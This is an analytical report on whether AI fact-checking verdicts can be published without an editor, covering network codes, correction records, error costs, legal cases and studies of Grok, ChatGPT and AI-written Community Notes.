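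The IFCN tightened its rules in 2020, requiring signatories to use several sources for contested evidence. Poynter reported at the time that assessors would also examine a random sample of each applicant's fact-checks. A rule on who must approve an automated verdict would be a comparable change. Other journalists have acted sooner on AI. Editor and Publisher's *SPJ overwhelmingly approves revisions to its Code of Ethics* reports that members of the Society of Professional Journalists in the US approved a revised code in autumn 2026. AI was the main reason for the update, but Noveck (2026) points out in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* that nobody can enforce the code.

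The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) has barely changed its rules on method, ethics and transparency. Article 2.J of its *European Code of Standards for Independent Fact-Checking Organisations* (2022) still had the same wording on the network's website in October 2024. By then, the network had added Russia to the countries that applicants may cover, but nothing about AI.

Changing article 2.J to allow unreviewed verdicts would be difficult. Major changes need the support of three quarters of all signatories, or 47 of the 62 counted in March 2026. Two fifths of signatories, or 25, can force a review of any part of the code within six months, so a group that wanted explicit rules on AI could at least start the process.

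### AI rules that organisations set themselves

Many fact-checkers have adopted guidelines on AI without waiting for the networks. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 50.4% had formal guidelines in 2025, up from 32% the year before, and another 27% were writing them. When AI had played a significant part in a fact-check, 40% disclosed this to readers, 4.6% didn't, and most of the others considered the question inapplicable.

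The Croatian fact-checking outlet Faktograf's *Code of Conduct on the Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Technologies* allows AI to help with research, translation, summaries and fact-checking, but not to make the final assessment of whether something is accurate. The person who used the system must review anything it generated, and for journalistic work an editor must check it too. This settles the question that article 2.J leaves open, because two people must check the text regardless of who counts as its author.

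Faktograf's rule also goes further than the European code by requiring a person to make the judgement. Under the code's article 2.J, software could choose the verdict as long as someone edited the article before publication. The difference may be small in practice, since an editor who agrees with a program's verdict has also made a judgement, but Faktograf's rule makes it harder to treat approval as a formality.

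Chatbots complicate even this policy. Faktograf allows them to summarise its articles for readers if it has helped to develop them and had a say in their training data. Yet it also requires someone to review all AI-generated content before sharing it, which isn't possible for answers that a chatbot writes on demand. Presumably, Faktograf would rely on editors having checked the underlying articles, but that protects readers only if the chatbot summarises them correctly. Rappler, in the Philippines, found that its chatbot Rai could mistake one person for another even though it used only Rappler's own archive. Rai wrongly told Gemma Mendoza, who leads the team behind it, that she was a widow. By September 2025, according to Nyariki, Mendoza had confined it to a single monitored chat room and was reviewing every response.

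Faktograf's caution seems to be typical. Fengler (2026), in *Fact-checking: between efficiency and control*, describes a comparison of guidelines from 18 fact-checking organisations, presented at a conference in Dortmund. The guidelines emphasise human oversight and accountability, and often prohibit automated production of content. They also largely match what fact-checkers said in interviews. Some organisations may have no such ban, and those that have published guidelines may be more cautious than those that haven't. Still, these rules probably restrict automation more than the IFCN's code does, although an organisation can change its own policy without outside approval.

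### How closely signatories follow the code

Article 2.J is hard to enforce because an article usually looks the same whether or not a second person edited it. Corrections leave more of a public record. *Beyond compliance* (Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John, 2026) examined the websites of 62 EFCSN signatories and found 490 corrections published by 42 organisations between January 2024 and mid-October 2025. Another 19 signatories (30.6%) had published none, and one had no visible corrections policy or list.

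In a random sample of 299 corrections, only 18.7% were substantial, meaning they changed the verdict or the method behind it. Most of the rest were small factual changes and updates, or fixes to spelling and style. If the sample is representative, the 62 organisations together published about 92 substantial corrections in over 21 months, or about one and a half each.

That number is small, but Brautović and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how openly organisations correct errors, not how many they make. An organisation with no corrections may be careful, may be hiding its mistakes or failing to notice them, or may have published few fact-checks. At the minimum output of four a month, an organisation would have published about 86 in the period. If one fact-check in 100 needed a correction, it would have a 42% chance of needing none. For an organisation that published 500, the chance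 would be under 1%. An organisation with many corrections may also be more honest than others rather than less accurate. The figures therefore can't serve as a human error rate to compare with a verifier's.

The researchers found that 37.5% of the sampled corrections did not explain what caused the error or update. Most of these may still have complied with the EFCSN's code, which requires an explanation only for substantial mistakes, and those made up less than a fifth of the sample. There is clearer evidence that some signatories broke the rule requiring them to tell readers that they can complain to the EFCSN, since 18 of the 62 (29%) provided no such information. The researchers relied on automatic translation for many of the websites and may have missed a few notices, but probably not enough to explain the whole result.

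Brautović and colleagues conclude that correction practices depend more on each organisation's culture than on shared norms, and that the networks don't supervise them systematically. They suggest a standard correction note with the date, the type of error, who was responsible and a short explanation. Their findings suggest that the code alone wouldn't reliably stop a signatory from publishing unreviewed verdicts. If assessors miss the absence of a notice that anyone can look for, they are unlikely to detect that a verdict was never edited. A signatory that published unreviewed verdicts openly, for instance through a public bot, would be much easier to catch.

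### Publishers outside the codes

The codes bind only organisations that were set up to fact-check and choose to join. Many fact-checkers haven't joined. The IFCN's 185 active and renewing signatories amount to about 42% of the 437 projects in the Duke Reporters' Lab's census, though the lab may count projects differently. Social media platforms and chatbot companies aren't signatories, so they can publish automated verdicts without an editor, a right of reply or a corrections page, and they have no accreditation to lose.

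The European Union has a separate code on disinformation for platforms, but the companies can choose which parts to accept. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network reports that Google Search, YouTube and LinkedIn have withdrawn entirely from the code's chapter on fact-checking.

The EU's AI Act applies whether or not a publisher has joined a fact-checking network. Article 50(4) requires publishers to disclose when AI generated a text meant to inform the public about matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control, and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) explains that, under a related code of practice, media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify for the exemption. A signatory that follows article 2.J would therefore usually not have to label an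 AI-written fact-check. A company that skips the review can still publish its verdict in the EU if it tells readers that AI wrote it.

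## What a wrong fact-check costs

Nakov and colleagues argued that one incorrect fact-check could seriously damage the organisation that published it. They didn't estimate the damage or weigh it against the good that correct fact-checks do, although the case for human review depends on both. The mistake also harms other people, most of whom have no say in whether the publisher uses an editor.

### Who pays

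Readers who trust a wrong verdict are misinformed and may repeat the error. When a fact-checker calls an accurate claim false, the person who made it can lose reputation, audience and income. John Stossel, an American video journalist, alleged in *Stossel v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022) that his advertising revenue had fallen from about $10,000 a month to about $5,500 after Facebook labelled one of his videos "partly false".

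An organisation that publishes a wrong fact-check has to look into the complaint, publish a correction and sometimes pay lawyers. Other fact-checkers can suffer too, because critics tend to treat them as a group. After PolitiFact withdrew a fact-check in 2021, an adviser to Senator Ted Cruz told people to take note the next time they read a fact-check from PolitiFact, FactCheck.org "ETC", according to Fox News' *Fact-checkers in 'embarrassing position' after lab leak theory about-face*.

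A publisher deciding whether to skip human review suffers only some of the harm from a wrong fact-check, so it may accept more errors than its readers would want.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a correct verdict is worth B, a wrong one costs C, and p is the chance that the verdict is right. On average, publishing it is worth

pB − (1 − p)C

This is more than zero only if

p > C ÷ (B + C)

| Cost of an error compared with the value of a correct verdict | Chance of being right needed to publish |
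|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 5 times | 83% |
| 10 times | 91% |
| 50 times | 98% |
| 100 times | 99% |

The figure of 50 is only an illustration. In these terms, Nakov and colleagues argued that C is far larger than B for a professional fact-checker, and that verifiers were far below the accuracy this requires.

The rule depends on the chance that a particular verdict is right, which can be far below the verifier's overall accuracy. The invented verifier that judged 90% of claims correctly still gave 80 wrong "false" verdicts for every 180 right ones. Publishing them would make sense only if an error did less than 2.25 times as much harm as a correct verdict did good. With abstention, the verifier gave 15 wrong "false" verdicts and 156 right ones, which raises that limit to about ten times.

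This rule gives silence a value of zero, so the harm from leaving a false claim unanswered has to be counted in B. If a correct verdict is usually worth $100 and an error costs $5,000, the verifier needs to be right 98% of the time. If the claim is a dangerous medical rumour that spreads further every hour, a prompt correct verdict might be worth $600, and the threshold falls to 89%. But the least evidence is available in the first hours after a claim appears, so the verifier is also less likely to be right.

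The rule also considers only publishing or saying nothing, but a fact-checker could ask an editor to read the verdict first. This review can be worth paying for even when a verifier passes the 98% threshold. If the verifier is right 99% of the time, with the same $100 gain from a correct verdict and $5,000 loss from a wrong one, each unreviewed verdict is worth $49 on average. An editor who approves all the correct verdicts and catches four in five of the wrong ones raises that to $89, so review is worthwhile if it costs less than $40 per verdict, including any loss from delay. That might buy ten minutes of a professional's time with a draft and its sources, but not several hours. If the verifier were right 99.9% of the time, review would be worth only $4 per verdict.

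Errors may also come in clusters. At an error rate of 1%, 10,000 verdicts contain 100 errors, which could be unrelated or could all be about the same person and come from one bad source. Software can repeat a mistake until somebody notices, whereas a journalist will probably hear about it before writing the next article. Once the software's mistake is found, though, one repair may fix every copy.

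Political balance matters for a similar reason. Suppose a verifier makes 20 errors about politicians, each equally likely to hurt either of two parties. The chance that at least 15 of them hurt the same party is about 4%. The publisher could call this bad luck, but that party's supporters would have little reason to believe it. C therefore depends partly on which errors the publisher has already made.

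### The BMJ's vaccine investigation

People can disagree even about what counts as an error. On 2 November 2021, the BMJ, a British medical journal, published allegations about Ventavia, a contractor that ran some of the test sites for Pfizer's COVID vaccine. Brook Jackson, who had worked there for two weeks, said that the company had falsified data, used poorly trained vaccinators and been slow to follow up side effects. Eight days later, Lead Stories, an American company that Meta paid to check facts, published *British Medical Journal Did Not Reveal Disqualifying And Ignored Reports Of Flaws* (2021). Facebook began attaching a "missing context" label to posts that shared the BMJ article.

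Miller (2021), in *Lead Stories' Response To BMJ Open Letter*, pointed out that Ventavia ran only three of the trial's 153 sites, while the BMJ's headline referred to "data integrity issues in Pfizer's vaccine trial". He also complained that the article gave Ventavia, Pfizer and the American drug regulator no chance to respond. Lead Stories had contacted all three. Ventavia told Lead Stories that Jackson had not worked on the Pfizer trial, but Jackson produced a letter welcoming her to the trial team.

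People had certainly misread the article. Lead Stories' *Context Matters* (2022) gives the example of the official Twitter account for Russia's Sputnik V vaccine, which attributed Ventavia's alleged misconduct to Pfizer itself. A French politician cited the article when he called for the suspension of Pfizer's vaccine.

*Facebook versus the BMJ* (Coombes and Davies, 2022) gives the journal staff's side. Lead Stories had identified no factual errors in the investigation, but its page had "hoax-alert" in the web address, carried a screenshot of the BMJ article stamped "Flaws Reviewed", and called the journal a news blog. It also discussed Jackson's tweets about vaccine policy, which have no bearing on whether Ventavia falsified data.

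The label was defensible, because Meta created it for content that is true but may mislead. But anyone who noticed the words "hoax-alert" would assume the BMJ had published something false, which made the presentation much harder to defend.

The two sides also disagreed about what the label did. Miller wrote that it placed no restrictions on traffic or visibility, but *In trying to tackle fake news, Facebook is cracking down* (Coombes and Davies, 2022) said that Facebook had reduced the article's distribution. Facebook's published policy supported Miller, but in September 2020 the company had told Stossel that fewer people were seeing one of his videos because a fact-checker had rated it "missing context". Facebook also told the administrators of one private group that a post linking to the BMJ's investigation was "partly false", a rating that Lead Stories had not given. A fact-checker that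 chooses a mild label may therefore still not control what readers see.

The BMJ had few places to appeal. Lead Stories refused to remove its article, and Meta said appeals had to go to the fact-checker. Meta's Oversight Board declined the case because its remit did not cover fact-checking labels. The journal also complained to the Poynter Institute that Lead Stories had broken the IFCN code's commitment to non-partisanship, and was still waiting for a reply in January 2022.

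A program could easily have found the figure of 153 sites, but it would have had more difficulty deciding whether leaving that figure out of the headline made the article misleading. People still disagree about that. For a verdict like this, p can only mean the chance that the verdict will withstand a serious challenge.

Automation would mainly increase the number of such disputes. This one took more than two months of emails, an open letter and several long public replies. If a verifier published 1,000 verdicts a day and one in 1,000 led to a similar dispute, staff would face a new one every day and have to defend judgements that none of them had made.

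### Defamation and liability

Stossel's lawsuit concerned two videos about climate change. Facebook put a "missing context" label on one, about California's 2020 forest fires, and linked to an article on Climate Feedback, a fact-checking website. In the article, Climate Feedback called the claim "Forest fires are caused by poor management. Not by climate change." misleading. Stossel objected that he had never claimed this. In the video, he acknowledged that climate change had made the fires worse, but concluded that bad policies were "the biggest cause".

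Matching claims to existing fact-checks carries this risk. Climate Feedback had written its article in response to several Facebook posts, and someone then had to decide whether Stossel's video made the same claim. A matching program could miss the small difference between "the biggest cause" and "the cause", but Stossel based his complaint about that video on it.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Stossel's case in October 2022 without letting him amend it. The judge thought a reviewer could reasonably find the disputed claim in the video, and treated the reviewer's reading of it as an opinion. She took the same view of the "partly false" label on the other video. Both labels linked to articles explaining them, and Stossel had not identified a false statement of fact in either. In the legal commentary *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Its Fact-Checking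 Explanations*, Goldman sees the ruling as another example of how linking to sources can protect a publisher.

An automated verdict could benefit from the same reasoning if it linked to real sources and described them accurately. But if the software invented a source, or wrote that a court had convicted someone who was acquitted, the publisher would have made a false statement of fact, and calling the verdict an opinion would not help much.

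As a public figure, Stossel would also have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendants knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the fact-check were automated, a court would presumably look at what the company knew, since the test can't sensibly be applied to a program. A publisher that kept using a verifier after learning that it confused people with the same name would have a weak defense. Private individuals in the United States can often win by proving negligence, which is easier.

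The court didn't need to consider Meta's other defence, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what other people publish on them. Meta could argue that the operator of Climate Feedback had chosen the labels and written the articles. This defence would be much weaker if Meta's own model had produced them.

In Walters v. OpenAI, an early American case about a chatbot, a Georgia trial court ruled for the company in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI's defence was helped by its warnings that the chatbot makes mistakes and by the journalist's disbelief of the answer. A company that offers its software as a fact-checker could hardly rely on similar warnings, because it wants readers to believe the verdict. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, so it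 is a poor guide to what would happen if thousands of people had read the false statement and believed it.

### PolitiFact and the origin of COVID-19

In September 2020, the virologist Li-Meng Yan told Fox News that the COVID virus was man-made and came from a laboratory. In *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, Funke (2020) rated the claim Pants on Fire for PolitiFact. He wrote that the virus's genetic structure ruled out manipulation in a lab, and cited a group of scientists and several public health authorities.

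On 17 May 2021, PolitiFact removed the fact-check from its database. In an editor's note, it explained that the scientists' assertion was now more widely disputed and called Yan's claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". The original text stayed online as an archived page.

PolitiFact's *Health misinformation site promotes conspiracy about coronavirus* (February 2020) had also checked a nearly identical claim, from an anti-vaccine website. PolitiFact added a similar note to that article on the same day but kept the rating of False. The two decisions are hard to reconcile. If the problem was that Pants on Fire means "ridiculous" as well as inaccurate, PolitiFact could have changed Yan's rating to False. If the dispute among scientists made any rating premature, it should have withdrawn the older one too.

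The withdrawal did not mean Yan was right. In PolitiFact's *Debating the origins of the COVID-19 virus*, one medical researcher called the virus's origins "a completely open question". Funke's article had also been more careful than its rating, since it allowed that the virus might have escaped from a lab where researchers were studying it. The mistake was to present the experts' confidence as proof. PolitiFact has no rating for an unsupported claim that nobody can rule out, which may have made the mistake more likely.

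According to the News Literacy Project's *The media's dismissal of the Wuhan lab theory*, some news outlets also revised or corrected their earlier reporting, and Facebook reversed a ban. Fact-checkers who depend on the same experts can all be wrong at once.

An automated verifier in September 2020 would have found the same statements and probably reached the same verdict. It might have helped more afterwards. PolitiFact took eight months to withdraw the fact-check, whereas software could check every old verdict against new evidence each week and alert an editor when experts begin to disagree. An organisation could do this without letting software publish anything.

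### What readers believe after a wrong verdict

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024, first released in 2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants saw only the headlines, while others also saw fact-checks by people or by ChatGPT 3.5. One set of participants said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it.

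ChatGPT correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and gave uncertain verdicts on the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed only three, labeled four as false and gave uncertain verdicts on 13. When it labeled a true headline as false, the share of participants who believed the headline fell by 12.75 percentage points. When it gave an uncertain verdict on a false headline, the share who believed it rose by about nine points.

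DeVerna and colleagues also measured how much more often people believed true headlines than false ones. Human fact-checks widened this gap by 18 points, while ChatGPT's did not change it significantly. Current models are far better at confirming true news, so this comparison is mostly of historical interest. The finding that people believe wrong verdicts is more relevant today, although it comes from only four headlines.

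He, Horne and Nevo (2026) later tested a much stronger model in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, building two fact-checking chatbots with GPT-5.1 and web search. One bot used left-leaning news sources and was told to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a bot and rated it again. Participants used both bots in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

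The bots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the bot, the experiment and whether the headline was true. The right-leaning bot was somewhat less accurate, so the choice of permitted sources may have affected the error rate. These are the average changes in trust:

| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the bot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
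| True, but the bot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, and the bot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, but the bot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Participants followed a bot's wrong verdicts about true headlines as readily as its correct ones. The bot's politics made little difference, even when participants noticed that they differed from their own, so political suspicion gave them little protection against its mistakes.

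These results allow a rough test of the break-even rule. In the first experiment, a "false" verdict lowered trust by 0.78 points when it was right and by 0.96 when it was wrong. If a point of trust is worth the same in both cases, an error does about 1.2 times as much harm as a correct verdict does good, and the bot needs to be right only about 55% of the time to break even. The result is almost the same in the second experiment.

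So the immediate effect on readers' trust can't justify a threshold of 98%. If an error does 50 times as much harm as a correct verdict does good, most of that harm must come from what readers do because of the wrong belief, or from damage to the people and organisations involved. The first is plausible for medical claims but less so for a routine political statistic. The estimate is rough because the bots presumably made their mistakes on the more confusing headlines, and the participants gave their new ratings straight after the conversation.

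Both studies also suggest that abstaining can do harm when readers see it. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the answer "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, but in the first experiment it also lowered trust in true ones. In the older study, an unsure answer from ChatGPT made people more likely to believe false headlines. A publisher that wants to stay neutral on a claim may do better to publish nothing than to say that its software couldn't verify it.

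Readers don't seem to distrust a verdict just because it comes from AI. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which 291 Americans saw posts labelled as checked either by AI or by people. Overall trust was about the same for both. Participants thought AI was better at spotting suspicious wording and people were better at piecing evidence together. They preferred a verdict with some explanation to one with none.

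None of these three studies measured whether a single error does lasting damage to a fact-checker's reputation. To find out, researchers would have to show people a wrong fact-check, tell them about the mistake and ask months later how much they trusted the organisation. They could also vary whether the organisation blamed a journalist or a program, since readers who trusted both equally beforehand might forgive one more readily than the other.

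A wrong fact-check could plausibly do serious damage, but the disputes provide only weak evidence of this, and the size of the damage is a guess. PolitiFact was still publishing ratings in autumn 2026, more than five years after it withdrew the Yan fact-check, so one prominent error need not destroy an organisation. PolitiFact may still have lost readers who never complained.

### Pressure on fact-checkers in 2025 and 2026

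The same error probably harms a fact-checker more now than it did in 2021. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey for 2025, 45.3% of organisations reported a fall in revenue. 22.6% described their finances as sustainable, 67.2% as vulnerable and 8.8% as in crisis. More than half got at least 50% of their income from a single source, so losing one funder's confidence could close them.

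About one in five organisations (20.4%) faced legal action over their journalism, up from 16.4% the year before. Nearly three quarters had budgets under $500,000. A $100,000 legal bill would use up a quarter of a $400,000 annual budget, even if the organisation won the case.

Political pressure adds to the risk. In the same survey, 29.2% of organisations reported pressure, restrictions or interference from government authorities. Harassment had become less common, but 65% still experienced it. Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez (2026) describe in *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* how populist movements and advocates of unrestricted speech came to see fact-checkers as censors. They also think AI makes the profession harder to justify, because readers may wonder why they need fact-checkers when they can ask a chatbot.

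Some of this hostility has little to do with accuracy. Angie Drobnic Holan, the IFCN's director, told the network's 2026 conference that critics had accused fact-checkers of bias "even when we made every effort to be fair", as Jacobson reports. Avoiding an error won't win over opponents who attack an organisation whatever it publishes, but a real error gives them an example that may convince neutral readers.

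The shortage of money also makes human review harder to afford. In 2025, 38.3% of organisations cut full-time staff, and only 23.4% added any. An organisation with fewer editors could check fewer claims or let software publish more, and many seem to have checked fewer claims. The share of organisations covering climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5% in a year, and coverage of every other topic in the survey fell too.

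## Automated fact-checks that reach the public without an editor

Many fact-checkers have been checking fewer claims, but X, formerly Twitter, has used AI to check more. Since 2025, its chatbot has given verdicts to anyone who asks, and AI programs have written fact-checks for users to rate. A few years earlier, the founder of PolitiFact tested instant fact-checks on a much smaller scale and decided that he needed an editor.

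### Squash

PolitiFact's readers had been asking since 2007 for its ratings to pop up on live television. Bill Adair, who founded the site, spent four years at the Duke Reporters' Lab trying to make this work. Adair (2021) describes the program, Squash, in *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform*. Squash sent audio from a speech to Google's transcription service and used ClaimBuster to pick out sentences that made factual claims. It then compared each sentence with a database of published fact-checks. If it found a match, a summary appeared on the screen for 15 seconds. Like the Aos Fatos bot Fátima, Squash only had to decide whether an existing fact-check applied.

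In its first live test, on Donald Trump's 2019 State of the Union address, Squash displayed 20 fact-checks. Six were "in the ballpark", according to Adair (2019) in *During State of the Union, a failure…and a glimpse of Squash*. In one bad match, described in a poster from Duke's Bass Connections (2019) programme, Squash matched Trump's statement that the state of the union was strong to a fact-check about undocumented immigrants handling the strawberries served to members of Congress.

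The next year's address produced 14 relevant matches and 20 irrelevant ones, so the share of relevant matches rose from 30% to 41%. In *Squash report card* (Adair, 2020), the team announced that Squash would now only recommend fact-checks and leave the final judgement to an editor. The team built a tool called Gardener, which let the editor choose the best match or reject them all.

An editor couldn't solve every problem. Squash found only two matches in more than an hour of a Joe Biden news conference, because fact-checkers had not yet checked most of what he said. Even a correct match could mislead viewers during a debate, because the candidates might have made two more claims by the time a "False" rating left the screen, and viewers could easily apply the rating to the wrong person.

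Current language models would presumably avoid most of Squash's silly matches, such as the one between a line about men walking on the moon and a fact-check about road permits, which shared the word "years". They can also make up for the shortage of existing fact-checks by researching new claims themselves. But the resulting verdicts lack the edited article that supported every Squash verdict.

Kavtaradze (2024), in *Challenges of Automating Fact-Checking*, studied a start-up that also set out to automate verification. Some of its problems were technical, including scarce data, weak algorithms and an inaccurate "AI editor". Others had more to do with the nature of the job. Many claims couldn't be sorted into true and false, the software's results weren't transparent enough, and the tool didn't suit the news industry. The study covers one company and predates current models, but only the technical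 problems are the kind that better models would solve.

### Asking Grok

In March 2025, X made the chatbot Grok free to all its users. Anyone can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?", and the answer appears publicly below it. Perplexity, an AI search company, has run a similar bot on X. Nobody reviews these answers before they appear, so the verification is fully automated.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks to the two bots between February and September 2025. That is about 14 times the number of professional fact-checks in Altuncu and colleagues' dataset, which contains 118,112 published over 30 years, though many of the requests concerned the same posts.

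The researchers also had human fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Their agreement with Grok (54.5%) and Perplexity (57.7%) was significantly lower. Versions of Grok that the researchers queried through its developer API agreed with the fact-checkers more often, at rates not significantly different from the human rate. One possible reason is that the public bot answered while the news was fresh, whereas later queries could draw on more evidence.

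Without the 64% figure, Grok would appear to be wrong almost half the time, but much of its disagreement with any one fact-checker is the kind another professional would also have had. The comparison still doesn't show that Grok is nearly as safe to publish as a professional, because agreement rates count minor differences and serious errors alike. The comparison is also with individual fact-checkers, whose work an editor would normally have reviewed before publication.

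The bots' disagreements with each other are better evidence of serious errors. Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated, and on 13.6% one called the post true and the other called it false. At least one of them must have been wrong each time, so at least one bot was seriously wrong on half that share or more, which is at least 6.8% of the posts both rated.

The comparison between Grok and human fact-checkers has also changed since the paper first appeared. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a September 2026 version with 1,555,275 requests and 188 rated posts. There, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap had shrunk from 9.5 points to 1.4, more because agreement among the fact-checkers fell than because Grok's agreement with them rose. The Grok figures in the two versions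 may not describe exactly the same system, but the larger sample makes it harder to argue that Grok is much worse than a single professional fact-checker.

Renault and colleagues also showed 1,592 Americans AI fact-checks, which made their beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity. In the experiments by He and colleagues, a bot's politics had made little difference, perhaps because participants had no prior opinion of those bots.

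People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. Earlier studies with professional fact-checkers and crowds found the same pattern in ratings, so this difference isn't good evidence that the bots are biased.

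### What Grok's answers contain

Wack and Warren sampled 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. The median reply took 59 seconds. Of the posts for which they recovered an answer, Grok called 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0%, and declined to judge 2.1%, which is a very low rate for software that people often ask about breaking news.

Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. About seven in ten would not meet the fact-checkers' codes, which require enough detail for readers to repeat the work.

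Wack and Warren also asked Perplexity's search model about a sample of the posts. When it reached a conclusion, it disagreed with about one in five of Grok's "false" verdicts. Perplexity may have been wrong, but each of these verdicts is a public accusation under a named person's post.

### The airport video

Grok's worst documented failures involve war footage. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (June 2025) examined the chatbot's posts from the first days of that conflict. One AI-generated video, said to show the ruins of Tel Aviv's airport, had more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies.

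Grok's replies contradicted each other, sometimes within a minute. Some denied that the airport had suffered such damage, while others said it had or placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok reported seeing "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" written in the video, whose only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Before users attached a correction to the post, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport.

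The correction was a Community Note, which users write and other users approve. Grok began citing it almost immediately. Its answers became more accurate once it could repeat a conclusion that people had already verified, though it still sometimes labeled the video as real.

DFRLab identified nearly 130,000 posts by Grok about the conflict but checked the accuracy of only a few groups of them, so the study doesn't provide an overall error rate. Grok also handled some rumours well. In more than 170 replies about whether an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, it consistently said it couldn't verify the claim. That model is now well out of date, but RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reported new errors after the strikes on Iran in early 2026.

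### How an AI program writes a Community Note

X admitted the first AI writers to Community Notes in September 2025. Unlike Grok's replies, their notes have to win the approval of human raters before the public sees them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the system, which they run. It works like this:

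1. A developer's program writes 50 trial notes. At least 95% of them need working links, 98% must pass a filter for abuse, and enough of them must score well with a model that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful.
2. X sends the program posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether the post is true.
3. The program researches a post, decides whether it needs a note and writes one.
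4. Community Notes contributors see the proposed note, with a label identifying it as AI-written, and rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.
5. An algorithm uses the ratings to decide whether everyone else will see the note.

X limits how many notes each program can submit, and the limit depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) ÷ all notes counted

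A program with 14 helpful notes and four unhelpful ones out of 100 has a hit rate of 10%, so it can submit 50 notes a day. At 20%, it can submit 500.

The algorithm in the last step doesn't simply count votes. As Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain, it gives more credit to notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. In simplified form, it tries to explain each rating like this:

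rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software estimates all of these values from past ratings, and only the note's helpfulness counts towards publication. Suppose 80 left-leaning raters, with a viewpoint of −1, give a note 1 point each, and 20 right-leaning raters, with a viewpoint of +1, give it 0. The average rating is 0.8. If we leave out the baseline and the raters' generosity, the formula fits these ratings with a slant of −0.5 and a helpfulness of only 0.5. If both groups had given the note 1 point, its slant would be 0 and its helpfulness 1.

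The approval step is a safeguard, but it protects only the people who wait for the result. Thousands of strangers can see a proposed note, whereas a draft that an editor rejects normally stays in the newsroom. In October 2025, an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that wrongly dated an MSNBC clip of a "No Kings" protest in Boston to 2017. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that the system never approved the note, but screenshots spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post he later deleted. The bot eventually acknowledged its mistake.

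### A field test with 1,614 notes

Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok-4-fast to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Their comparison of the two sets of notes uses 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. It also appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 as *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?*

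Raters of every political leaning preferred the AI notes on average:

| Raters | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Yet X showed fewer of the AI notes to the public:

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the public | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Found not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
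| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Shown, among notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |

The number of ratings probably explains the difference, because the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. The program could write about a post only after enough users had questioned it, so its notes usually came later and fewer people rated them. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness, at 0.21 against 0.18, but their advantage in publication was not statistically significant.

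The AI writer did especially well on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, the kind Grok got badly wrong during the war.

The study measured whether raters found the notes helpful, not whether the notes were accurate. A rater may find a note helpful because it is clear and polite and cites Reuters, which the AI notes cited nearly five times as often as the human ones. Notes with these qualities are often accurate, but they can also be confidently wrong.

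### Can raters replace an editor?

Raters do catch mistakes. They rejected two AI notes that CJR found, one claiming that Trump's presidency had ended in 2021 and another calling him a private citizen while he was in office. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID vaccines that found 97% were entirely accurate. Most newsrooms would probably accept that result, though the study predates AI writers and its subject has unusually good sources.

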